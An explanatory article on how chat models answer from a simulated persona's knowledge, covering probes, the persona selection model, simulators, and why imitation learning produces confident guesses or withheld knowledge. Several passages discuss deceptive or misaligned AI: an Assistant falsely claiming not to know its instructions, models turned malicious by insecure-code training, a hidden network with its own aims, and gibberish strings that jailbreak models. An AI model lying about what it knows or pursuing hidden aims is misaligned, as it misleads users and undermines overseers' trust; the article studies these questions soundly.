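# Language models that answer from a simulated character's knowledge rather than their own

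## Characters, networks and whose knowledge an answer shows

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting how a piece of writing will continue. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a network to continue a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, and show the user the assistant's lines. The assistant is in that sense a character, and readers expect different characters to know different things. They expect a pharmacist, but not a six-year-old, to know the usual dose of a common drug. What the character would know may differ from what the network learned in training. The network may therefore produce an exact answer without good grounds because the character would have one, or leave out a fact it learned because the character would not know it.

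### From predicted text to an assistant

Training starts from a very large collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the network the opening of a document. The network computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to make that token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers call the trained network a base model. To generate text, software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

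Predicting text well at this scale requires a good deal of information about the world. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Continuing that page reliably requires knowing how to multiply. In another example, which is a story, a woman called Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. A sensible continuation has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. Such a simulated speaker is called a persona, a term that covers real people and forum posters as well as invented characters and fictional robots.

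A base model does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore format the input as a transcript, with a label before each turn, and end it just after the assistant's label, which makes a reply the most probable continuation. Early systems could work with this method alone. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

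Developers now also change the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the network further on example answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the network's own answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Together these stages make up post-training, and the default persona that results is the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, the view the Anthropic essay is named after, post-training mainly refines a character the network could already simulate. How much of a chat model's behaviour this view explains is unsettled, and the essay doesn't settle it. Either way, after post-training the network still produces the Assistant's lines token by token, and on request it will produce other speakers' lines in the same way.

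### Encoded knowledge and imputed knowledge

It is easy to confuse what the network knows with what the character knows, so two terms are useful. Encoded knowledge is whatever a test can elicit from the network without supplying the answer. Imputed knowledge is what the network's predictions imply that the current speaker knows.

If a user asks a chat model to write the lines of a physician explaining the plague in 1348, the physician will probably talk of bad air. If the user asks the same network for a modern encyclopedia entry, the entry will name a bacterium. The encoded knowledge is the same in both cases, but the imputed knowledge differs. The imputation shows only in which continuations get a high probability, and the network need not contain a list of what the physician knows. The same is true of the Assistant, but that character has no counterpart outside chat conversations. A novelist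 can look up what a medieval physician believed, but it is much less clear what a helpful AI would know about an obscure researcher's birthday.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model attaches "70 per cent sure" to a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be correct. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Text prediction guarantees neither. A network with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability over all 365 dates, which would accurately reflect its lack of information. But the software then picks a token, and the answer gives a single date, worded just as a well-documented date would be. "I don't know" appears only if the speaker would be likely to say it.

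### Testing what a network encodes

Researchers can therefore learn little about the network from a single answer. They have several ways to learn more, and they usually switch off web search so that they measure only the network.

One is to ask differently. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, take a fact from Wikipedia and show the network the page up to the point where the answer stands. The network must either complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the same passage. They then ask four ordinary questions without the passage, varying the wording and the direction: where a band played its first gig, say, and which band played its first gig at that club. Let g(q) be the number of right answers to question q divided by the number of right and wrong answers together. On their definitions,

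- the network encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the passage;
- the network knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every one of the four questions.

Facts that meet the "at least one" standard but not the "every" standard may be present but hard to reach. Prompting is an imperfect test because a failed prompt doesn't rule out a better one that would succeed. A successful answer may also come partly from inference from the surrounding text, which is why Calderon and colleagues switch off step-by-step reasoning when they test for encoding. Grading can introduce further errors. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* that strict graders reject right answers in unexpected wording and so underestimate what a network knows.

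Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times, sampling tokens at random so that the answers can vary. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) count a fact as missing if the right answer appears in none of six attempts and as known if it appears in all six. They exclude everything in between because they regard knowledge as a spectrum, and they concede that the labels may be imperfect. Checking only whether the answers agree would be less reliable, since a model can repeat a popular misconception every time. Repeated sampling also doesn't change which character is answering. The plague physician might never mention a bacterium in a thousand answers, and that wouldn't show whether the network encodes the fact that a bacterium causes plague.

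Probes seem to offer a way past the speaker. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's internal activity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition of knowledge that lets a probe and the network's ordinary output compete on equal terms. They collect plausible answers to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and compute the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

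K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

In their worked example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Pairing each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. If answers are scored by the probability that Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, will write them, "BMW" scores highest and K is 3/8. With a probe's scores, K rises to 8/8. The fuller answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, so on this question sampling would have missed a right answer that the probe scored above every wrong one.

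A successful probe is not enough to conclude that the network "really" knew. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that such a probe shows that someone can read the information off the internal activity, but not that the network uses it to produce its answer. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses truth probes that failed once the test statements contained negations, which suggests that they had been tracking some other feature. And a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, so its score may reflect the probe more than the model, as Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers*. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task.

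Even a sound probe cannot completely rule out the character's influence, because the activity it reads comes from a prompt that may have set up a persona. Experiments are needed to determine whether the persona changes what the network represents as true. In practice, "the network encodes this fact" means "the network passed this test", and the claim is better supported when tests with different weaknesses agree.

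### Four cases

Crossing the network's knowledge with the speaker's gives four combinations.

| | The speaker would know | The speaker would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the fact | A user asks for the capital of France. The Assistant answers "Paris". | A user pastes in a draft and asks who wrote it. The Assistant says it has no way to tell, though the network can produce the name. |
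| The network does not encode the fact | A user asks for a little-known researcher's birthday. The Assistant gives an exact date, which is wrong. | A user asks what they had for breakfast. The Assistant says it doesn't know. |

Paris and breakfast present no problem. The birthday is a confident guess, meaning a specific answer given without hedging even though the network has weak grounds for it. The draft involves withheld knowledge, meaning knowledge that the network encodes but leaves out because the speaker would lack it.

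The birthday case comes from a real test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. They compare such answers to those of a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns nothing. The comparison concerns only incentives, but a character may also play a part, since the requested format fits only a speaker who has a date to give.

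The draft case is also real, but less clear-cut. The LessWrong post *claude knows who you are* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 could name the post's writer from a short new piece of prose. In an empty chat, Claude said it knew nothing about the writer, which was reasonable because it had no text to work from. But even when given the prose, Claude sometimes needed encouragement, partly out of concern for privacy and partly because it insisted that it couldn't do the task. Reluctance over privacy is a refusal and does not count as withheld knowledge. The claim of inability comes closer to withheld knowledge, because hardly any human helper could recognise a stranger from a few paragraphs, and the Assistant talks as though it had the same limit. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports similar results with her own unpublished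 drafts, and says the reasons Claude gave for naming her were often nonsense. Some LessWrong commenters had little success with the test, and Piper's friends who publish almost nothing under their own names stayed anonymous.

A model can be right to leave out what it knows. A reader of historical fiction, for example, wants a physician in 1348 to be ignorant of bacteria. The omission is a failure when the user wanted the fact but got an answer limited to what the character knows, particularly if nobody asked for a character.

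### Guessing, withholding, lying and not knowing

Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author could write this same sentence while knowing better and wanting the character to be wrong, while believing it, or for some purpose outside the story, such as sending readers a coded message. If we replace the author with the network, the first case is close to withheld knowledge and the second is close to a confident guess.

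None of these answers has to be a lie. A speaker lies by asserting something they believe to be false in order to mislead. The physician who blames bad air believes that explanation. The Assistant that supplies a birthday speaks as a character who knows the date, and the network contains no more accurate date. Characters can also lie. If a developer tells a chat model to keep its standing instructions confidential, the Assistant can honestly reply "I can't say", but if it claims not to know the instructions, it is saying something false and is in a position to know that. A lie hides a fact that the speaker is taken to know, whereas withheld knowledge is known only to the network.

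Plain ignorance is a condition of the network, and it can produce very different answers. Asked for an unknown birthday, one model abstains and another names a day in June, though both may encode equally little about the date. A wrong answer does not establish ignorance, however. Simhi and colleagues separate errors made because the model lacks the knowledge from errors made despite having it, and many of the second kind have nothing to do with a character. The question may ask for the fact in an unfamiliar direction, for example by giving the club and asking for the band. To call an omission withheld knowledge, one has to show that it depends on the speaker, by keeping the question fixed, changing who is supposed to be answering, and checking whether the fact then appears.

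## The view that a chat model is a text predictor playing a character

Since 2022, several writers have proposed that a chat model is a text predictor and that the speaker in a chat is one of many characters it can produce. They all hold that what the character is supposed to know affects the model's answers. They disagree about how much difference post-training makes and whether anything besides the character affects those answers.

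### Simulators and the speakers they simulate

Before ChatGPT, people who wrote about AI safety often sorted the systems they expected into three designs. As the blog Astral Codex Ten describes them, an agent pursues a goal without further instruction, a genie carries out orders, and an oracle answers questions. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that OpenAI's GPT networks fit none of these designs, and called the networks simulators and the characters in their text simulacra. janus compared a network to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person carrying out a plan, although the plan belongs to the person and not to the laws. Likewise, a network can produce a smuggler's scheme without sharing the smuggler's aims, and can just as readily produce the border guard who foils it.

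janus also proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis". A predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and those agents can pursue their goals well or badly. The predictor's own power sets an upper limit on their skill but no lower limit. The thesis concerns goals, but a similar asymmetry holds for knowledge: a network can portray a speaker who knows less than it encodes, but when the speaker is supposed to know more, something else has to fill the gap.

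*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small example of how a network might learn to track what a speaker believes. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without labelling the authors. Of the articles the network produced, 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with type B, and the rest only with type O. A probe on the network's activity at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A text 89 per cent of the time.

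An ideal predictor of such an encyclopedia would weigh each possible author by how well that author fits the text so far, and then average what each would write next:

P(next words | text so far) = Σₐ P(author a | text so far) × P(next words | author a, text so far)

The formula has no term for whether a statement is true, so truth affects the prediction only through what the likely authors would write. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a network trained on people who disagree to have beliefs of its own, because beliefs belong to the individual speakers it models. The network does encode what each type of author would write. We need experiments to tell whether a real network also encodes which statements are true, perhaps by grouping reliable speakers together.

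Andreas found a similar pattern in ordinary prose from a version of GPT-3. In his prompt, Pat watches a demonstration of a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt called Pat a physicist, the continuation had Pat correctly predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the narrator then explained the mistake. The model encoded the physics in both cases but attributed it to Pat only when Pat was a physicist.

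A model's answers can also omit facts it has learned when nobody has asked for an ignorant character. Andreas discusses an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent, although neither prompt contained facts about the questions. Some of the gain may have come from caution, since a careful speaker can avoid falsehoods without supplying more facts. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, 42 per cent of the answers were not truthful, which Andreas attributes partly to gaps in what the network had learned.

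### Invention, honest error and deception

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor because its part takes shape during the conversation instead of being scripted in advance. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot usually hasn't chosen an object and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. A model that can write hidden notes could avoid this by recording an object there. Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters likewise fit the conversation at any point, and that each new line rules some of them out.

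They use this picture to separate three kinds of false answer. A chatbot may simply make something up. It may say something false "in good faith", when it plays a truthful character but the network's weights contain wrong information. Or it may play a deceiver. Their example of good faith is a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which names France as the current champions, as a knowledgeable person would have done in 2018.

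Shanahan and colleagues propose to tell these cases apart by repeating the question. Invented answers should vary widely in meaning between attempts, while good-faith errors should stay much the same. A deceiver's answers may also stay the same within one conversation, but they should change with the listener. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who posed as each buyer in turn could expose the lies. By this test, the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai were inventions.

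The test can't identify withheld knowledge, because the plague physician's consistent answers would look like a good-faith error. Post-training also makes the test less reliable. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-trained models, unlike base models, largely settle the topic of their reply to an open-ended prompt before the first token. A post-trained model's invented answer might therefore stay the same when regenerated, although DeepSeek's dates changed. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and warned that further training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters.

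### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to finished chat products. They propose, in their persona selection model, that the network learns to simulate many personas while it learns to predict text, and that post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, which users mainly deal with.

On this view, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers train the network to give reply y to message x, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. The strictest version treats training as Bayesian updating:

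P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

A character gains weight in proportion to how likely it was to give that reply. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong, but the looser idea accounts for some odd results. In one experiment they cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The network presumably still contained the modern figure, but training had turned the Assistant into a nineteenth-century character, and the model answered with what that character would know.

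Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character. They are wary of attributing beliefs to the network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story. In their example, a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may have meant the character to be right but not known the true figure. Both explanations fit the persona selection model, because the author is still trying to write what the character would say, and the error would count against it only if it were a coded message to readers. When chat models miscount the letter r in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues suspect that the network doesn't know the number, so even a careful Assistant gets it wrong.

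Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how the Assistant should respond when asked about confidential standing instructions. Both "I don't know" and "I can't say" would keep the instructions confidential, but "I don't know" would be a lie. They predict that training on this lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so they recommend "I can't say". They report no experiment on this case.

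A model can falsely claim ignorance without simulating a character who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that has learned two personas: Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who pretends not to know, or it might use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob for this one. Bob doesn't know the answer, so he isn't lying, but the user still doesn't get a fact that the network encodes. The two replies could be identical. A follow-up question about an event from 2023 might help to tell which happened, since Bob should be ignorant of that too, but the network could switch back to Alice before answering.

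### From masked agent to simulation engine

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an agent with its own aims, often pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Such a network might leave out a fact for reasons unrelated to what the Assistant knows or wants. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine, which computes what the Assistant would do and has no aims. On this view, if an answer is worse than the network's encoded knowledge would allow, the cause is either the network's model of the Assistant or its limited ability to portray that character.

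An intermediate view adds a router, a simple mechanism that selects which persona answers. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, the router might try one persona after another until one held the user's attention, even though none of the personas had that goal. The switch from Alice to Bob is another example. Marks and colleagues also consider an extra character between the network and the Assistant, such as an actor who distorts the part for private reasons. The network might also be simulating a whole story in which a helpful Assistant goes bad as part of the plot.

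Marks and colleagues give evidence against both extremes, but it is not conclusive. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. One might expect a network with strong aims of its own to show them outside chats as well, but the researchers see little sign of this in typical cases.

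Another experiment challenges the view that the network is a neutral engine. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The network continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Because the network was continuing the user's words, a neutral simulator had no reason to favour the Assistant's preferred task. Defenders of the neutral engine view can reply that the Assistant's traits affect how the network simulates other speakers. If preferences can carry over in this way, assumptions about knowledge might too, though the coin experiment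 didn't test that.

### The Assistant's place among the personas

If the Assistant is a persona, the network should represent it much as it represents other personas. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each, with five versions of the instructions for every role. For each role, they averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that stayed in role, which gave the role a position in a high-dimensional space. They then computed the directions along which the roles differed most.

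The main direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters towards the other. The default Assistant was only 3 per cent of the full range from the consultants' extreme. It was well inside the range on the other nine directions that Lu and colleagues checked. They named the line from the average role to the Assistant the "Assistant Axis".

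The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activity of base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often continued sentences beginning "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant. Shifting a finished model away from the Assistant end changed who it claimed to be. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, but after the shift it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

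Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. In simulated chats, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. They measured identity, style and harmful replies, so their results don't show whether a model that has drifted also answers factual questions differently. Persona directions explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in internal activity during ordinary chats, and the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

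Other work from 2026 suggests that the Assistant has a special status among the personas. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which captures how widely the network spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. In post-trained models, it was three to four times lower on text the model had written itself than on other text. When five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap between its own text and other text. The post-trained version had its lowest entropy when it had written the text as the default Assistant and was also reading it as the Assistant.

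G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulation towards "enaction", in which the network treats the Assistant's words as its own actions. They also discuss a simpler cause that may explain part of the effect. Even base models become more certain after a run of unsurprising text, and the Assistant's turns should be unsurprising to a network trained on them repeatedly. Low entropy also doesn't make an answer accurate, because a network can put nearly all its probability on a wrong date.

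G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B summarise 30 news articles in the voice of each of 22 characters. The model then judged, as each character and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written a given summary. If all personas had equal standing, a pirate who was shown a dragon's summary might be expected to compare the pirate's style with the dragon's. That comparison predicted the verdicts of distinctive characters poorly. A better predictor was how much more uncertain the network was about the text as the Assistant than as the pirate:

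ΔH = H(text, read as the Assistant) − H(text, read as the pirate)

G. then tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best reference points. So even when the model plays a pirate, its judgements seem to depend on a comparison with the Assistant. G. argues that, on a simple simulator account, the Assistant's own judgements would depend on a similar comparison with the base model, but found no sign of this. The evidence is mostly correlations within a single model.

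The privileged position may also depend on how a user asks for a character. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three settings in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model: the default Assistant, role-play in which the model was told to be a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, and stories with characters in them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of simpler components called features. Role-play personas kept many of the features associated with the Assistant, which story characters mostly lacked. One feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the Assistant and for every role-play persona, including the dog. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B. Danilov and colleagues didn't test factual knowledge, but their results suggest that a chat model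 told to be a medieval physician may answer differently from one asked to write a story about him.

### What would count against the account

The persona selection model would be seriously weakened if much of a chat model's text served some purpose other than portraying a character. Such text may be hard to recognise, because the account can attribute an odd answer either to the character or to the network portraying the character badly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to combine two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who answers "no" to apparent trick questions. They treat strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests as bugs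 that corrupt the portrayal. Both explanations are plausible, but they were devised after the behaviour was observed.

Some of the best-known evidence has the same weakness. After training on code with security holes, models expressed a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that a person who inserts such holes is more likely to be malicious. But if the models had remained harmless, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. A comparison between two kinds of training is harder to explain both ways. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code did not make the model broadly malicious. The main difference was what the code implied about the character writing it, which should matter if the persona selection model is right.

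Crediting a character with a model's behaviour requires a similar comparison. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, placed models in story worlds based on books and scripts, and compared each character's choices with those the same model made without the persona. In three-quarters of choices, the model's default action was one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. Much of a convincing performance can therefore be the model's default behaviour.

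The account predicts little about factual errors until someone specifies what the character would know, which is fairly easy for a medieval physician but hard for the Assistant. One can explain an invented birthday by describing the Assistant as the sort of character who would know it, or explain a model's declining to answer by describing the Assistant as honest about its limits, but neither description would have predicted which response the model would give.

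The account is better at predicting how errors would change with the speaker. If the network encodes a fact that the current speaker wouldn't know, switching to a better-informed speaker should make the fact appear in the answer, as happened when Pat became a physicist. If the network doesn't encode the fact, a better-informed speaker can't make the answers more accurate, but may make them sound more certain. If researchers changed the speaker across many questions and found no effect on accuracy or confidence, the character would not explain these errors, and a simpler cause, such as training that rewards guessing over leaving an answer blank, would explain them better.

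## Why imitating a better-informed speaker leads to confident guessing

A network learns to predict what people wrote without seeing everything they knew when they wrote it. A local historian may take the year a library opened from a council record that isn't in the training data. The network still has to predict the historian's sentence, so it learns to state a year as confidently as someone who has checked.

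Machine learning researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning. Developers collect demonstrations, such as a driver's steering or a person's written answers, and train a model to give them as high a probability as possible. Supervised fine-tuning does this with example answers, and the first stage of training does it with text from much of the internet.

### Drawing the missing fact at random

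Let x be the words a speaker writes and h some information that the speaker has and the network lacks. The network's prediction averages over the possibilities:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the probability the network assigns to each possibility h given its evidence, and P(x | h) is the probability that a speaker who had observed h would write x. One way to sample from P(x) is to draw h at random from P(h) and then write what a speaker who had observed h might write. The network need not carry out these two steps, but its answers occur with the same frequencies as if it did.

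Suppose a user asks when a small town's library opened. The network gives 1908 a probability of 0.5, 1911 a probability of 0.3 and 1913 a probability of 0.2. The speakers it imitates know the year, and they hedge in 2 per cent of their answers whichever year it is. The network's rate of hedging is then

P(hedge) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.02

The network's uncertainty has dropped out. If its probabilities are calibrated, 1908 is right half the time on questions like this one, and the network also names 1908 half the time. Adding up the chances that the year it draws is the true one gives

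P(right) = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If the software always chose the most probable year and left the wording alone, 50 per cent of the answers would be right, but the network would still hedge in only 2 per cent of them. A reader who assumes that people state a date without hedging only when they know it would expect nearly all the answers to be right.

The assumption of calibrated probabilities is reasonable for base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that when base models answer without step-by-step reasoning, their confidence, measured by how often sampled answers share a meaning, closely matches their accuracy, even in models with under a billion parameters. A network can therefore word its answers too confidently even when its probabilities are calibrated.

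The fixed 2 per cent is less realistic. People hedge more about obscure facts, which a network is also least likely to have learned, so a network that copies their hedging will often hedge where it should. The argument therefore implies overconfidence mainly about facts the speakers knew much better than the network does, such as their own birthdays.

The speaker's advantage can be skill rather than knowledge of a hidden fact. For example, demonstrators might be able to do a sum in their heads or accept a small penalty to use a calculator. If they are good at mental arithmetic, they will seldom use the calculator. A network that learns to imitate them but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator as seldom as they do and get more sums wrong, even though it sees the same numbers.

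Work on imitation learning describes the general problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, calls the loss that results when a teacher acts on information the student can't see the "imitation gap". Earlier events sometimes reveal part of that information, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) proposes a method that infers it from the history. Developers could also put whatever the demonstrators knew into the prompt, but the network would guess at anything they left out, and its answer would look the same as an informed one.

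Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how a model's wording changes when it is given more information. They gave a small reasoning model 100 difficult maths problems, with and without the worked solution in the prompt, and counted ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". The average fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8 when the model could see the full solution. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution visible cut its score on a 2024 competition exam from 55 to 20 per cent, while fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without it left the score at 51 per cent. The model had learned to write as if it could see the solution, and this made it worse at maths when it couldn't. Kim and colleagues measured wording and accuracy, so their results don't show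 how far the model's stated confidence departed from its accuracy.

### Imitating a speaker who knows less

Under the same formula, the network withholds knowledge when it is better informed than the speaker. Suppose the network gives 1908 a probability of 0.95, but it is continuing a forum thread in which nine out of ten posters say they don't know. The hidden information now includes whether the poster knows the year. A network that predicts the thread well will write "I don't know" 90 per cent of the time and "1908" about 9.5 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.95). Its near-certainty affects only which year appears in the replies that give one.

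This failure is usually less harmful than a confident guess, but it can lead evaluators to underestimate what a network encodes. It also adds unnecessary steps, as when a network good at arithmetic uses a calculator as often as its demonstrators did. A single model can show both failures if its demonstrators knew more than it encodes in one field and less in another.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes a similar loss of skill. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The best player therefore opens with a diamond. Suppose a network learns from players who choose at random and is then asked for a winner's moves. Only a quarter of the random players who open with a diamond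 win, compared with half of those who open with a heart, so two-thirds of all winners opened with a heart. The network also opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would have played the other two rounds correctly after a diamond, but it chooses its first move as if a weaker player were going to make the rest.

### How a written guess becomes evidence

Since the network predicts each token from all the text so far, its own guesses become part of the evidence for whatever follows.

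*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. When it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model must choose for itself, it gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the box it picked holds the prize, but it is wrong half the time.

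Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. After watching an informed expert, the model should update by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

After making the choice itself, it should not update at all:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model took without knowing θ. Such an action carries no information about θ, so the factor P(a | θ) drops out. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the mistake of keeping that factor. Ordinary text prediction is prone to this mistake because it treats every earlier token the same way, whoever wrote it.

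In the library example, suppose the software happens to pick 1911. The network gave that year a probability of only 0.3, but an informed speaker who says 1911 is almost certainly right. The reply may then mention that the library opened in the year of George V's coronation, a detail that fits the guess and makes it look better supported than it is. Douglas and colleagues give a similar example in which a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper, then continues as if Maxwell were the author.

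The guess also changes how well informed the speaker appears to be. Suppose the network begins with even odds that the speaker knows the year. It expects an unhedged date from 98 per cent of speakers who know and 10 per cent of those who don't. After an unhedged date,

P(speaker knows) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.91

An admission of doubt later in the reply is now less likely, although the network has learned nothing about the library.

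Ortega and colleagues show how such errors can build up in a simulation with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert, who knows which is best, picks it 60 per cent of the time. The imitator played three runs of twenty rounds. When it treated its own earlier picks as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these it chose the same poor machine nineteen times, although only five rounds paid out. When it ignored its picks and learned only from the payouts, it came to favour the best machine in all three. The effect should be small when the rest of the text contains a lot of information about what is hidden, and large when the text is vague, as with a bare question about a library.

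More recordings of experts do not solve the problem, because they show only what follows an informed choice. Ortega and colleagues propose asking an expert what they would have done at each point the model reaches. Douglas and colleagues argue that developers can instead retrain a model on its own actions and their results. The model's choices in those records don't depend on hidden facts, so it learns to stop treating its choices as clues to such facts. They demonstrated this with small models in simple games, and suggest it as one reason why reinforcement learning improves assistants. The results have to come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that merely adding a model's text to the next training set would confirm its delusions.

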